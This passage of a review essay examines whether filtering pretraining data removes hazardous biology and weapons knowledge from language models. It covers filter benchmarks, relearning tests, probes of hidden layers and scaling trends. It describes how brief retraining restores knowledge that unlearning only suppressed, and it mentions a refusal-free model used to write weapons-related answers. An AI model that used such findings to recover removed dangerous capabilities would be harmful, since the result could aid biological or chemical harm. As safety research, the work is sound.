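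The differences between the filters are harder to interpret. The weak filter had the lowest score on the robust questions and the highest on the cloze questions, but sampling error alone could produce either result. O'Brien and colleagues judged the weak filter the most effective overall because the strong filter lowered MMLU scores by 1.7 points. That drop is about twice the typical chance gap between two runs on MMLU, if scores vary as much as Madaan and colleagues found.

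The apparent gains in general ability are even less certain. The weak-filter model averaged 57.9% on the four general tests, compared with 56.1% for the baseline, but nearly all of that gain came from LAMBADA. The baseline's LAMBADA score is 47.1% in one of the paper's tables and 51.9% in another, so the test seems too unstable to show that filtering helped.

O'Brien and colleagues also scored high-school and college biology separately, to check whether filtering had reduced the model's knowledge of harmless biology. They plotted the results but didn't give the numerical scores, and they described the effects on general abilities as minor. Their claim that filtering caused no net loss applies only to subjects outside biology.

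### What remained

The cloze scores are consistent with no residual knowledge, but they do not prove it. For the weak filter, the 95% interval due to the choice of questions is about 24% to 29%. At 29%, the model would retain more than a third of the baseline's 11-point margin above guessing.

The filtered models scored between 34% and 37% on the robust multiple-choice questions, clearly above the 25% expected from guessing, but much of that margin could come from the wording of the options. The three larger models used to pick out the shortcut questions each answered between 638 and 696 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. Excluding the 405 that all three got right, each answered 233 to 291 of the 868 robust questions correctly, or 27% to 34%.

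However, spotting the right option may itself take some knowledge of biology. On the 405 shortcut questions, the baseline scored 73.3%, the weak-filter model 56.8% and the strong-filter model 49.1%. If the shortcuts had depended only on features such as the length of the options, filtering should have made little difference. Filtering seems to have removed some of the ability to recognise a true statement among the options. The larger models had trained on ordinary text, so their 27% to 34% may be more than a model with no knowledge of biology could score.

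O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which is applied after a model has been trained. The method adds small sets of parameters at several layers and trains them to push the model's internal activity on harmful text away from its original direction, while keeping its activity on harmless text the same. In one version, they also trained the model to withstand deliberate disturbances of its internal state. The circuit-breaking models scored slightly lower than the filtered models on the robust questions and slightly higher on the cloze questions.

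Circuit breaking may get a better multiple-choice result than filtering because it disrupts the model whenever it processes biology, including when it compares answer options. A filtered model can still read a biology question normally, and it does well when the prompt supplies a passage with the answer, so it can use every clue in the options even if it lacks the facts. If so, the better result does not show that circuit breaking removed more knowledge.

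### Adding false documents

O'Brien and colleagues expected that teaching a model false biology would work better than leaving it without the knowledge. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write two false versions of the papers on hazardous subjects. One changed names, numbers and technical terms in ways a non-expert would not notice. The other kept each paper's main subject but replaced the content with jumbled school-level cell biology. They then mixed these documents into the final phase of training for models whose data had gone through the strong filter.

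The false documents did not substantially lower scores and often raised them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the questions. They also suspect that the unrelated falsehoods did not form a coherent false belief.

There may be a simpler reason for part of the increase. For the subtle version, Claude was instructed to preserve common knowledge and change only college-level material, so those documents probably still contained a good deal of correct biology. In either case, if researchers replace a withheld set with text that uses the same vocabulary, multiple-choice scores can rise even though the new text does not state the withheld facts.

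### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues targeted a wider range of text, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of identifying it, from a list of names to a large language model that classified each document using written rules. Another method flagged documents that a language model specialised in harmful text predicted much better than a second language model did.

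The researchers had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version of it without the usual refusals answered questions from WMDP. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules in its prompt did best on these documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used the smaller model for the full scan and tried adding either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the list of names.

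They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and one on filtered text. To give both the same number of documents, they drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool. The small classifier on its own worked as well as the version with the list of names. Adding the large model made the filter worse, and the filtered model then scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one.

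The method that did best on the synthetic documents therefore did not produce the best filter. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents, and that a short prompt may not capture what counts as harmful. The test was unusually easy, because the same family of models wrote both kinds of document and all the documents were answers to exam questions. Real pages mix subjects, mention facts in passing and use many styles. The test may also have favoured the large model, which was judging text that it or a close variant had written.

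Filtering with the small classifier lowered accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, but did not significantly lower scores on harmless chemistry and biology, general exam questions, prose, code or mathematics. Chen and colleagues report this as a 33% reduction in accuracy above chance, with a wide margin of error. They chose the filtering threshold from several, and found that more aggressive filtering mainly lowered chemistry and biology scores.

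The baseline knew very little to begin with. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is

accuracy = 25% + 75% × k

By this formula, Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model answered about 12% of the questions from knowledge, and their filtered model about 8%. O'Brien and colleagues' baseline answered 37% of the full set of WMDP-Bio questions from knowledge, and their weak-filter model 22%. All four figures are probably too high because of shortcuts, but they show that there was much less knowledge to remove in Anthropic's experiment.

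### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed ordinary biology from the training data of models with 254 million parameters. The corpus was 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, and they used Wikipedia's own topic classifier to give each article one label. Articles labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. The weak filter removed only these articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Every model trained for the same number of steps, and the results are averages over three runs.

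The models were too small for WMDP to be informative, so Shilov and colleagues measured the loss on held-out articles instead. Differences in loss are hard to interpret because each further reduction takes more compute than the last. They therefore trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted the formula

loss = α × C^(−β)

where C is the training compute, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each group of subjects. The curve converts a filtered model's loss into the compute that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.

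| Test articles | Biology removed | Biology and neighbouring subjects removed |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% less compute | 96% less compute |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% less | 67% less |
| Culture, geography, history | 10% more | 15% more |

The model trained on weakly filtered data predicted biology articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a twentieth of the compute. Removing three more subjects made its biology predictions barely worse, but greatly reduced what it learned about those subjects. General knowledge improved because the filtered models used the saved training steps on other articles.

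The change in loss is less dramatic than the 95% figure. If β were 0.1, for example, a twentyfold cut in compute would raise the loss by only about 35%. Part of the difference in loss also reflects vocabulary and style rather than knowledge, as with any loss on domain text.

The study's main purpose was to test an alternative to filtering that tolerates labelling errors. The method reserves part of the model for biology and deletes that part after training, so biology in mislabelled articles does less harm. It reached 99% on the biology articles and 38% on the neighbouring subjects, which suggests that some biology had survived the weak filter in articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment.

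### Newer experiments

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used text closer to hazardous biology. They trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers, plus specialised text on four subjects. One was virology, with about 40 million tokens of research papers, roughly 0.25% of the total. To test filtering, they trained separate models with particular subjects left out. Across a range of model sizes, filtering raised the loss on the removed subjects but changed it only a little on the others.

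Most of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed from the final phase were scientific papers, so their filtered models were trained on less research writing as well as less biology. Roland and colleagues avoided this confound by keeping a large stock of general papers in every corpus and preparing them in the same way as the specialised ones. A difference in loss on virology papers should therefore reflect the subject rather than the format.

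*DETER* (2026) swapped the subjects of the Wikipedia experiment, removing medicine and treating biology as the related subject to preserve. It mainly studies a way of suppressing knowledge during pretraining, but it also reports the effect of filtering alone. The filter removed the most strongly medical documents from a web corpus, up to 20% of all tokens, and the models had between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters. The study measured each model's loss on the correct answers to exam questions, which is higher when the model assigns those answers a lower probability. Filtering raised this loss by 1.24 to 1.39 on medical questions and by 0.30 to 0.49 on biology questions. On general questions, the loss changed by no more than 0.10 in either direction.

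The loss in biology was therefore roughly a quarter to a third as large as the loss in medicine, although biology was not the target. This fits the Wikipedia result. It also qualifies a conclusion by O'Brien and colleagues, whose models performed well without nearly a tenth of their documents. They came to think that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That seems right for distant subjects such as law or history. For neighbouring subjects, the loss depends on where the filter sets its boundary, and general benchmarks contain too few questions on those subjects to show it.

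### Why the effects differ in size

The scores from the two experiments that used WMDP look more similar when compared on the same kind of test. The table shows points above the 25% expected from guessing and uses the results from O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter.

| Experiment and test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Share of the margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, all multiple-choice questions | 27.8 | 16.2 | 42% |
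| O'Brien and colleagues, robust questions | 18.0 | 9.0 | 50% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, cloze questions | 11.3 | 1.8 | 84% |
| Chen and colleagues, multiple-choice questions | 8.7 | 5.8 | 33% |

On ordinary multiple-choice questions, O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed 42% of the margin above chance and Chen and colleagues' removed 33%. The difference is within the uncertainty of Anthropic's result. Most of the fourfold difference in points (11.6 versus 2.9) comes from the stronger baseline in *Deep Ignorance*. The near-total loss in that study appears only on the cloze test, which Anthropic did not report.

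The protein experiment by Maiwald and colleagues also suggests that a filter's effect depends on what the unfiltered model can do. Their two largest models lost the most on the virus families that the unfiltered models predicted best, with correlations of about 0.5 between initial ability and loss. In the largest model, one family accounted for more than three quarters of the total loss across the families with enough test sequences. The unfiltered models predicted that family much better than any other.

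The filters also had different targets. O'Brien and colleagues built their word list from a collection that included the papers behind the WMDP questions, so their filter targeted what the test covers. Chen and colleagues' classifier looked for harmful information. The WMDP questions were deliberately written to exclude sensitive information, so a page that answers one may look harmless to such a classifier and stay in the corpus. Chen and colleagues' filter could therefore be better at removing dangerous text than its small effect on WMDP scores suggests. For the same reason, the near-chance cloze scores in *Deep Ignorance* are stronger evidence of missing knowledge about the test's subjects than about hazardous biology as a whole.

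O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much text, while Chen and colleagues reported a threshold at which scores on harmless chemistry and biology were preserved. A lower threshold would probably have reduced hazardous knowledge more, but also lowered those scores.

A subject is easier to remove when the rest of the corpus teaches little of it. Roland and colleagues removed three or four categories at a time from a collection of children's stories with 48 categories, then measured what share of the baseline's training was needed to match the filtered model's loss. For stories about a deadline, the share was 65%, because other stories had taught the filtered model most of what it needed to predict them. For biology in the Wikipedia experiment, it was about 5%. Specialised biology has its own names, terms and findings, which rarely appear elsewhere, so removing the articles about it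 removes most of the text a model could learn it from.

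## Is the missing knowledge absent or only hard to elicit?

A model that fails every question about a subject may have stored nothing about it, or it may hold information that the questions don't elicit. If the search missed a few documents, even a counterfactual model trained from scratch may have learned a fact too weakly to answer questions about it. The relearning test checks for such knowledge by training the model a little more and measuring how quickly its scores rise.

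### How the relearning test works

Unlearning methods often only suppress knowledge, so the model still stores it but no longer uses it in its answers. A little further training can undo the suppression, even if the training text is not about the removed topic. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe an unlearned model that scored 29.9% on WMDP-Bio. After training on a handful of examples from the material that unlearning was supposed to preserve, it scored 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. So few examples could not have taught it the answers to about 400 more questions, and it almost certainly stored most of them already.

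Training a model on text about the removed topic teaches it new facts, so a higher score afterward does not by itself show that the model already had the knowledge. Researchers therefore measure how quickly the score rises. A model that still stores the knowledge should need only a few training steps to use it again, while one that never acquired it has to learn each fact at the normal rate, which for most facts takes many exposures.

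Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some facts and tested them on others. They chose facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, so the retraining didn't teach the models the test answers. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model after the same extra training. This ratio somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 80% on four-choice questions, a model that knew nothing would still score 25% by guessing, which is 31% of the original model's accuracy.

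Deeb and Roger also give an exact definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the model's parameters after training and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer if

I( U(θ) ; Y ) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the World Health Organization, founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the parameters after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. The same condition works for a counterfactual model, with A(D ∖ S) in place of U(θ). Its parameters can depend on the answer only through the documents that remain in the corpus, so the condition fails if the search missed a supporting document or if the answer follows from other text.

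### The never-taught model as yardstick

Deeb and Roger point out that the number of training steps a model needs to recover a fact means little without a baseline. If a model recovers a fact after 50 steps, researchers can't tell whether the fact was hidden or whether 50 steps are enough to learn it.

Feng and colleagues show that the score can rise even when a model has no knowledge to recover. They trained a model on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about invented authors, then tested it on other questions from the same set. The model predates the questions, so it could not have known the answers. Its accuracy on the held-out questions still rose significantly, which Feng and colleagues attribute to misleading patterns in the questions. A researcher who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might conclude that it had retained the facts.

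The right comparison is therefore a model of the same design that never trained on the material but gets the same extra training. Deeb and Roger ran this control for randomly generated birth years. The control model reached at most 31.2% accuracy, a little above the 25% expected from guessing, so in that test the extra training taught it very little about the answers.

A model trained on certain documents can match the predictions of one trained without them almost perfectly and still relearn their content much faster. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second one on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two were nearly indistinguishable. When they next trained both models on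 Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialized model that had been trained to copy the same predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's advantage must therefore have been in its parameters, and testing its predictions could not have revealed it.

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked whether relearning and other tests can distinguish suppression from absence when the truth is known. He taught two small models the birth cities of invented people. As a baseline for absence, he repeated the training without 48 of those people. As a known case of suppression, he applied unlearning only to the upper layers and froze the lower ones, which left the information in the lower layers unchanged.

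The hiding models and the never-taught model answered the questions equally badly. To compare them on other tests, Kaleem used a separation score, where 0.5 means that a test cannot distinguish a model from the never-taught one and 1 means that it always can. For relearning, he trained each model on half of the forgotten people and measured how much it improved on the other half. The table shows results for the larger model, which has 596 million parameters, except that the relearning range for the hiding models covers both sizes. NPO and RMU are unlearning methods. NPO trains a model to make the forgotten answers less likely than before, and RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on the forgotten topic.

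| Model | Linear probe, last layer | Relearning gain |
|---|---|---|
| Facts hidden on purpose | 0.83–0.88 | 0.65–0.80 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.57–0.62 | 0.58–0.61 |
| Unlearned with RMU | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Kaleem concludes that linear probes and relearning give opposite results for the unlearned models. The table supports this for RMU, where the probe detected no knowledge but the model relearned quickly. For NPO, the two scores are almost the same. The disagreement there depends on a second scale, which expresses each result as a fraction of the gap between the never-taught model and the fully taught one. Kaleem warns that this scale is unstable for relearning. He also ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model, so how much its result varies by chance is unknown.

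A simpler check, whether the right answer has an unusually low probability, flagged every unlearned model in the study. A model that never learned where someone was born should not make the true city less likely than other cities, but the unlearned models gave it a far lower probability than the never-taught model did. Even with RMU, the mildest case, it was typically about 2,000 times less likely. Such a low probability is a sign of suppression, and a counterfactual model should not show it because nothing in its training pushed the answer down.

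### The Harry Potter books

Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter version of the model that stores each source in its own set of neurons. The training data was 3.8 billion tokens from C4 web pages and the seven Harry Potter books. They sorted the web pages into 5,000 groups by subject and treated the books as one more group. To test the model, they compared it with one of the same size trained on the web pages alone.

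With the books' neurons switched off, the first model predicted text from the books only as well as the comparison model. Its truth ratio on 200 questions about the stories also fell to the comparison model's level. When prompted with the opening sentence of the first book, it continued with a report about a city council.

Ghosal and colleagues then searched for prompts that would make each model reproduce passages from the books. They divided the length of each passage by the length of the shortest prompt that produced it. This ratio is high for memorised text because a short prompt can produce a long passage. The model with its neurons switched off had ratios similar to those of the comparison model.

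For the relearning test, the researchers trained the models on part of the books and measured the loss on another part. A standard model unlearned with NPO recovered within 10 training steps. The model with the books' neurons switched off improved at nearly the same rate as the model that had never trained on the books. Comparing only the two methods would have shown which held up better, but not whether it held up as well as never training on the books.

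The comparison model was trained without the Harry Potter books, but it had probably still learned something about the stories, because a large sample of web pages is likely to include reviews, summaries and fan pages. It is the right comparison for testing what the books contributed, but it would be too lenient for testing whether a model knows nothing about the subject.

### Relearning in *Deep Ignorance*

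In a much longer relearning test, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subjects. The models' scores on hazardous biology stayed low throughout. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's internal activity on harmful text, failed much sooner. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the methods applied after pretraining.

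When the models were also trained on Wikipedia text that was not about the removed subjects, the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The models protected by circuit breaking must therefore still have had the knowledge, but the filtered models showed no sign of having it.

The slow relearning fits the idea that the filtered models had never acquired most of this knowledge. The 305 million tokens amounted to about 0.06% of their pretraining text. A model without the knowledge should learn something from them, but not everything the baseline learned from a much larger corpus. The result shows that filtering delayed learning, not that the models could not learn the subject. Maiwald and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps.

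In one test, though, the filtered models' multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but their cloze scores did not, when O'Brien and colleagues directly adjusted the models' internal activity to bring out correct answers. The researchers suspect that the adjustment made the models better at spotting clues in the answer options. Uncovering hidden facts should have raised the cloze scores too.

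O'Brien and colleagues could compare their filtered model with the unfiltered baseline and with circuit breaking, but not with a model known to have seen none of the material. Most unlearning studies use the filtered model for that comparison, but here it was the model being tested, and its filter may have missed some documents. Their results rule out a large store of suppressed knowledge much more convincingly than a small one. They also say that such tests give only a lower bound on what someone could recover, because a better method might recover more.

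### Answering with a passage supplied

A filtered model may be unable to recall a fact but still able to use it if given it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a different biology paper. They asked for questions that non-experts would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models answered the questions "closed-book", without the abstract, and "open-book", with it.

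The filtered models did well on the open-book questions, so filtering had removed facts but not the ability to find answers in a technical passage. Models that Cohen and colleagues trained on text without names showed the same pattern. In both cases, most of the training text remained, so the models could still learn to read.

Models with circuit breaking did poorly on the open-book questions, even though the prompts contained the answers. Their low closed-book scores may therefore reflect trouble with biology text rather than missing knowledge. A model that passes the open-book test but fails the closed-book one probably lacks the fact. Researchers could run this comparison on any counterfactual model before concluding that its knowledge is gone.

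The open-book test is narrow because its questions were easy to answer from the abstract. A filtered model might do much worse if it had to combine the passage with background knowledge that the filter had also removed. A good open-book score therefore does not mean that the model could match the baseline on every task if given the missing documents.

### The hidden layers of Evo 2

Training linear probes on a model's hidden layers is another way to look for knowledge that its answers do not show. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, did this with Evo 2, which learns to predict DNA sequences much as a language model learns to predict text. Evo 2's developers had excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi.

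Wei, Che and colleagues used published laboratory measurements of how mutations affect such viruses. Evo 2's own probabilities were almost useless for ranking the mutations, with an average correlation of 0.03. A linear probe on its hidden layers reached about 0.16 on most of the same data. For a second trait, measured in 369 examples from a single type of virus, the best layer gave a correlation of 0.46. Wei, Che and colleagues conclude that the model probably acquired this knowledge during pretraining despite the filter. They add that the correlations for mutations are modest and the results do not show a real-world threat.

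The probes might also have picked up patterns that require no knowledge of genomes. To check, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.1, a text model that was not trained on DNA sequences as such. Evo 2's correlations were 53% higher for mutations and 77% higher for the second trait, so the text model reached roughly 0.10 and 0.26, more than half of Evo 2's correlations in both cases. Only the difference between the models can count as evidence of what Evo 2 learned in pretraining. Some of that may be general knowledge about genes, learned from the bacteria, animals and other organisms that stayed in the data.

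The biggest gap in this evidence is that no unfiltered version of Evo 2 exists for comparison. If probes on an unfiltered version also reached 0.16, the filter would have removed nothing detectable from the hidden layers. If they reached 0.5, the filter would have removed most of what the probes could detect. As a substitute, Wei, Che and colleagues used ESM 2, a model trained on protein sequences including viral ones, which did about as well as the probes on Evo 2. But ESM 2 has a different design and different training data, and the researchers scored its own predictions instead of probing it.

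Maiwald and colleagues compared each filtered protein model with an unfiltered one of the same size, a comparison that Evo 2 lacks. They used probes to predict which parts of a protein touch each other when it folds. In the models with 150 million to 3 billion parameters, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the probes' precision on viral proteins by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. Filtering therefore reduced the information in the hidden layers, but only slightly for this task.

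The twins also show that a relearning result depends on which model it is compared with. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. Its average correlation with measurements on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model without extra training. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which finished 0.091 ahead, so the gap between the twins shrank by only about a fifth when both received it. Most of the filtered model's gain was thus a general improvement that both models shared. Training on the removed viral proteins, by contrast, restored almost all of the lost performance. Each result comes from a single seed.

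### What relearning speed cannot settle

A model can learn a fact quickly in a relearning test without having already stored it. A model trained on a lot of general biology should learn a specialised finding faster than one that was not, because it has already learned the terms and the related facts. The comparison model therefore has to differ from the tested model only in the withheld documents. Even then, faster learning could come from a weak memory of the fact or from stronger knowledge of related facts.

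Slow relearning does not prove that the knowledge is absent either. Deeb and Roger note that some methods are designed to make further training slower or harder. They also warn that a model could still hold each fact in a different part of its parameters, so training on some facts would not bring back the others.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) gives a small example in which training on unrelated text failed to reveal knowledge a model still had. After an edit suppressed a memorised secret, fifty training steps on background text did not bring it back. But a probe could still read the secret perfectly, and one training step on the secret itself restored it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did not improve after training on Wikipedia, but this would therefore be weak evidence that the knowledge was absent without their much longer test on the removed subjects.

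The speed of recovery also depends on the format of the retraining text. Feng and colleagues found that unlearned models usually needed fewer examples to recover when the retraining text had the same format as the unlearning text, such as multiple-choice questions for both. A slow recovery may therefore partly reflect a mismatch between formats. Researchers also need to check what else the training changes. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), two unlearning methods produced models that recovered sooner than models retrained without the data. A third method also allowed quick recovery, but its speed is not comparable with the others' because accuracy on the knowledge it was supposed to keep had fallen to zero.

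Relearning speed is even weaker evidence about single facts. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measured how accessible the forgotten knowledge still was inside unlearned models and then retrained them. Greater accessibility correlated with greater overall recovery (0.71 on one version of the measure), but it did not predict which facts would return. The paper suggests that retraining on a few facts reopens a pathway that many facts share, and that events during retraining largely determine which ones reappear.

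After withholding the documents for one fact, researchers could compare how fast the counterfactual model learns that fact and an invented one of the same kind. They could train some copies of the model on the statement that Dante was born in Florence, and others on a statement about the birthplace of an Italian poet who never existed. If the copies learned both equally fast, there would be no sign of a remaining trace of Dante's birthplace. If they learned Dante's faster, the model might have kept a trace of the fact, or it might only associate Dante with Florence because the city comes up in so much of the text about his life.

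## Do results from small models hold at larger scale?

The largest models pretrained for the experiments above had about 7 billion parameters. Developers now release models more than 200 times that size, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion, so results from the small models may not carry over.

Filtering may well work less well for larger models. Chang and colleagues and the *Hubble* experiments found that larger models need fewer exposures to learn a fact, so the few documents that a filter misses could be enough to teach it. Larger models may also be better at inferring what the corpus leaves out, as GPT-4 was in Treutlein and colleagues' tests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is unclear whether larger models that learn more from each example need increasingly extensive filtering.

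There is also reason to expect the gap between the baseline and the counterfactual model to widen as models grow. Much of what a small model learns from any text is vocabulary and grammar, which it can also learn from other text, so it has little specialised knowledge to lose. A larger model learns much more from specialised documents, and a filtered model of the same size is trained without them.

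Three studies trained filtered and unfiltered models at a range of sizes, and in all three the gap between the two widened with size. The studies measured this gap in different ways, and none trained a model with more than 5 billion parameters.

### Converting loss into compute

Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and measured their loss on medical papers. To compare the sizes, they converted each loss into training compute, as Shilov and colleagues did for Wikipedia articles, and calculated

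slowdown = C_f / C_b

where C_f is the compute spent on the filtered model and C_b is the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. If a filtered model takes 1,000 units of compute to reach a loss that an unfiltered model reaches with 50, the slowdown is 20.

At 1.8 billion parameters, removing whole medical documents caused a slowdown of about 30 times, and replacing individual medical tokens with a placeholder caused a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. Both slowdowns were smaller for smaller models.

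Rathi and Radford gave each model training text in proportion to its parameters, so compute grew with the square of the parameter count. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 1/84 as many parameters (84² ≈ 7,000). The table also shows how much higher the filtered model's loss would be if loss fell with compute as C^(−0.1), an exponent used only for illustration.

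| What the filter removed | Slowdown | Unfiltered model with the same loss | Filtered model's loss compared with an unfiltered one of its own size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | 30 | 330 million parameters | 1.4 times |
| Individual tokens | 7,000 | 22 million parameters | 2.4 times |

The exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain. By the same arithmetic, the smallest model in the series used about 890 times less compute than the largest, so the 7,000-fold slowdown seems to depend on extending the unfiltered models' trend line below the smallest model. Still, the difference between 30 and 7,000 is far too large for extrapolation error to explain.

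Measuring loss also makes this kind of filter look better, because the filter works by stopping the model from learning to predict medical tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models on questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

They also asked common health questions and had another language model grade the answers. The models trained with token filtering answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the baseline. For example, when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, they said that a cold involves low temperatures.

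### Why removing tokens worked better

Rathi and Radford compared the two kinds of filter most closely at 521 million parameters, where they varied the share of removed tokens from 3% to 50%. Token filtering preserved biology better throughout this range.

Medical text is scattered across the corpus. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and about 37% were more than a tenth medical. The remaining 40% or so contained a few medical tokens. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing them therefore deleted about as much harmless text as medical text, and left the medical passages in all the other documents.

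Choosing a filter by standard accuracy measures would have led to the wrong one. The document classifier had an F1 score of 0.94 on its own test and the token classifier had 0.89, but labelling whole documents is a poor way to find scattered information.

In models of up to 521 million parameters, filtering that began 40% of the way through training was roughly a tenth as effective as filtering from the beginning. This is further evidence that experiments restarted from a checkpoint can understate what the withheld documents contributed.

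### Specialised subjects up to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The smallest trained on about 1 billion tokens and the largest on about 100 billion. At every size, 1% of the text was specialised material, split equally among virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. For the scaling test, the filtered models were trained only on the general text and virology.

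As with the children's stories, they reported the compute ratio, which is the share of its training that a baseline of the same size needed to match the filtered model's loss. A ratio of 1 means filtering had no effect, and a ratio near 0 means the filtered model learned almost nothing about the subject. These ratios can't be compared directly with Rathi and Radford's slowdowns, because a half-trained large model differs from a fully trained small one.

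As the models grew, the ratio fell on the removed subjects but stayed about the same on general text and virology. Roland and colleagues suggest this is because larger baselines gain more from material found only in the specialised documents.

The larger models also trained on more text, including more specialised text. The smallest baseline had about 2.4 million tokens on each subject and the largest had about 250 million, so the gap might have widened because the larger baselines had more to learn from, whatever their size. Rathi and Radford's design has the same problem.

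The trend also rests on few runs at the largest sizes. Roland and colleagues trained three models per condition at each size up to 800 million parameters, but only one per condition at 2 billion and at 5 billion. At 5 billion, one score for a related method they were testing jumped away from its trend. They attribute the jump to the training settings, but a single run can't confirm that.

They also trained the models briefly on the removed subjects, and the larger filtered models recovered less. This is partly due to the test's design, because every model got the same half a million tokens per subject, which was about 22% of what the smallest baseline had trained on and 0.2% of what the largest had.

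### Viral proteins up to 3 billion parameters

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. They used about 315 billion tokens for each model, so any change with size came from the model and not from the amount of training data.

The gap still widened. The table shows how much better the largest models predicted the effects of mutations than the smallest did, measured by correlation with laboratory results.

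| Proteins tested | Improvement, unfiltered models | Improvement, models trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Non-viral | +0.232 | +0.231 |

The filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins (95% interval, 13% to 60%) and 99% as much on non-viral proteins. The filter's effect on this test was statistically significant only at the two largest sizes, with a drop of 0.068 at 650 million parameters and 0.124 at 3 billion. A researcher who tested only the smaller models could have concluded that the filter had no effect on this ability.

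Maiwald and colleagues trained their models for fewer steps than the design's original developers did. In the two largest sizes, the effect of filtering on the loss was still growing when training ended, so longer training would probably have made it larger.

The difference in effect between broad and narrow filters also grew with model size. The broadest filter removed about 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest, and at 650 million parameters it raised the loss on viral proteins about 1.6 times as much. When a filter removed only some groups of viruses, the models got worse mainly on those groups, which suggests that they did not easily infer one group's properties from the others.

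Further training on the removed proteins undid the filter's effect with only modest compute at every model size. The compute needed rose with size because larger models had more to recover, even though they learned faster. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models or to the removed data. They trained each model with only one seed, so the exact shape of these trends is uncertain.

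### The gap and the remaining knowledge can both grow

In the protein experiment, the filtered models improved with size, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. So the gap between them, which reflects the effect of the withheld documents, can widen with scale even as the filtered models' residual knowledge increases.

The formulas for loss show the same thing. Suppose that loss falls as C^(−β) for unfiltered models and as C^(−γ) for filtered ones. The slowdown then grows in proportion to

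C^(1 − γ/β)

If γ equals β, the slowdown is the same at every size. If γ is half of β, training with 100 times as much compute makes the slowdown ten times larger, even though the filtered model's loss keeps falling. Rathi and Radford found that filtering lowered the exponent for medical text.

The two expectations at the start of this section are therefore compatible. A researcher testing whether certain documents taught a model something compares models trained with and without them, and the gap should be easier to detect in larger models. A developer who wants a model to lack dangerous knowledge cares about how much it still knows after filtering. A filter that keeps a small model safe could leave a much larger one with enough knowledge to matter, even if the larger model lost more.

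### Missed documents in a larger corpus

Larger models also train on larger corpora, so the same filter misses more documents. Suppose 20 documents in a corpus of 550 billion tokens state a certain fact, and a filter catches 98% of them, leaving 0.4 on average. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens with the same mix of text would contain about 545 of these documents, and the same filter would miss about 11. To leave only 0.4, it would have to catch about 99.93%.

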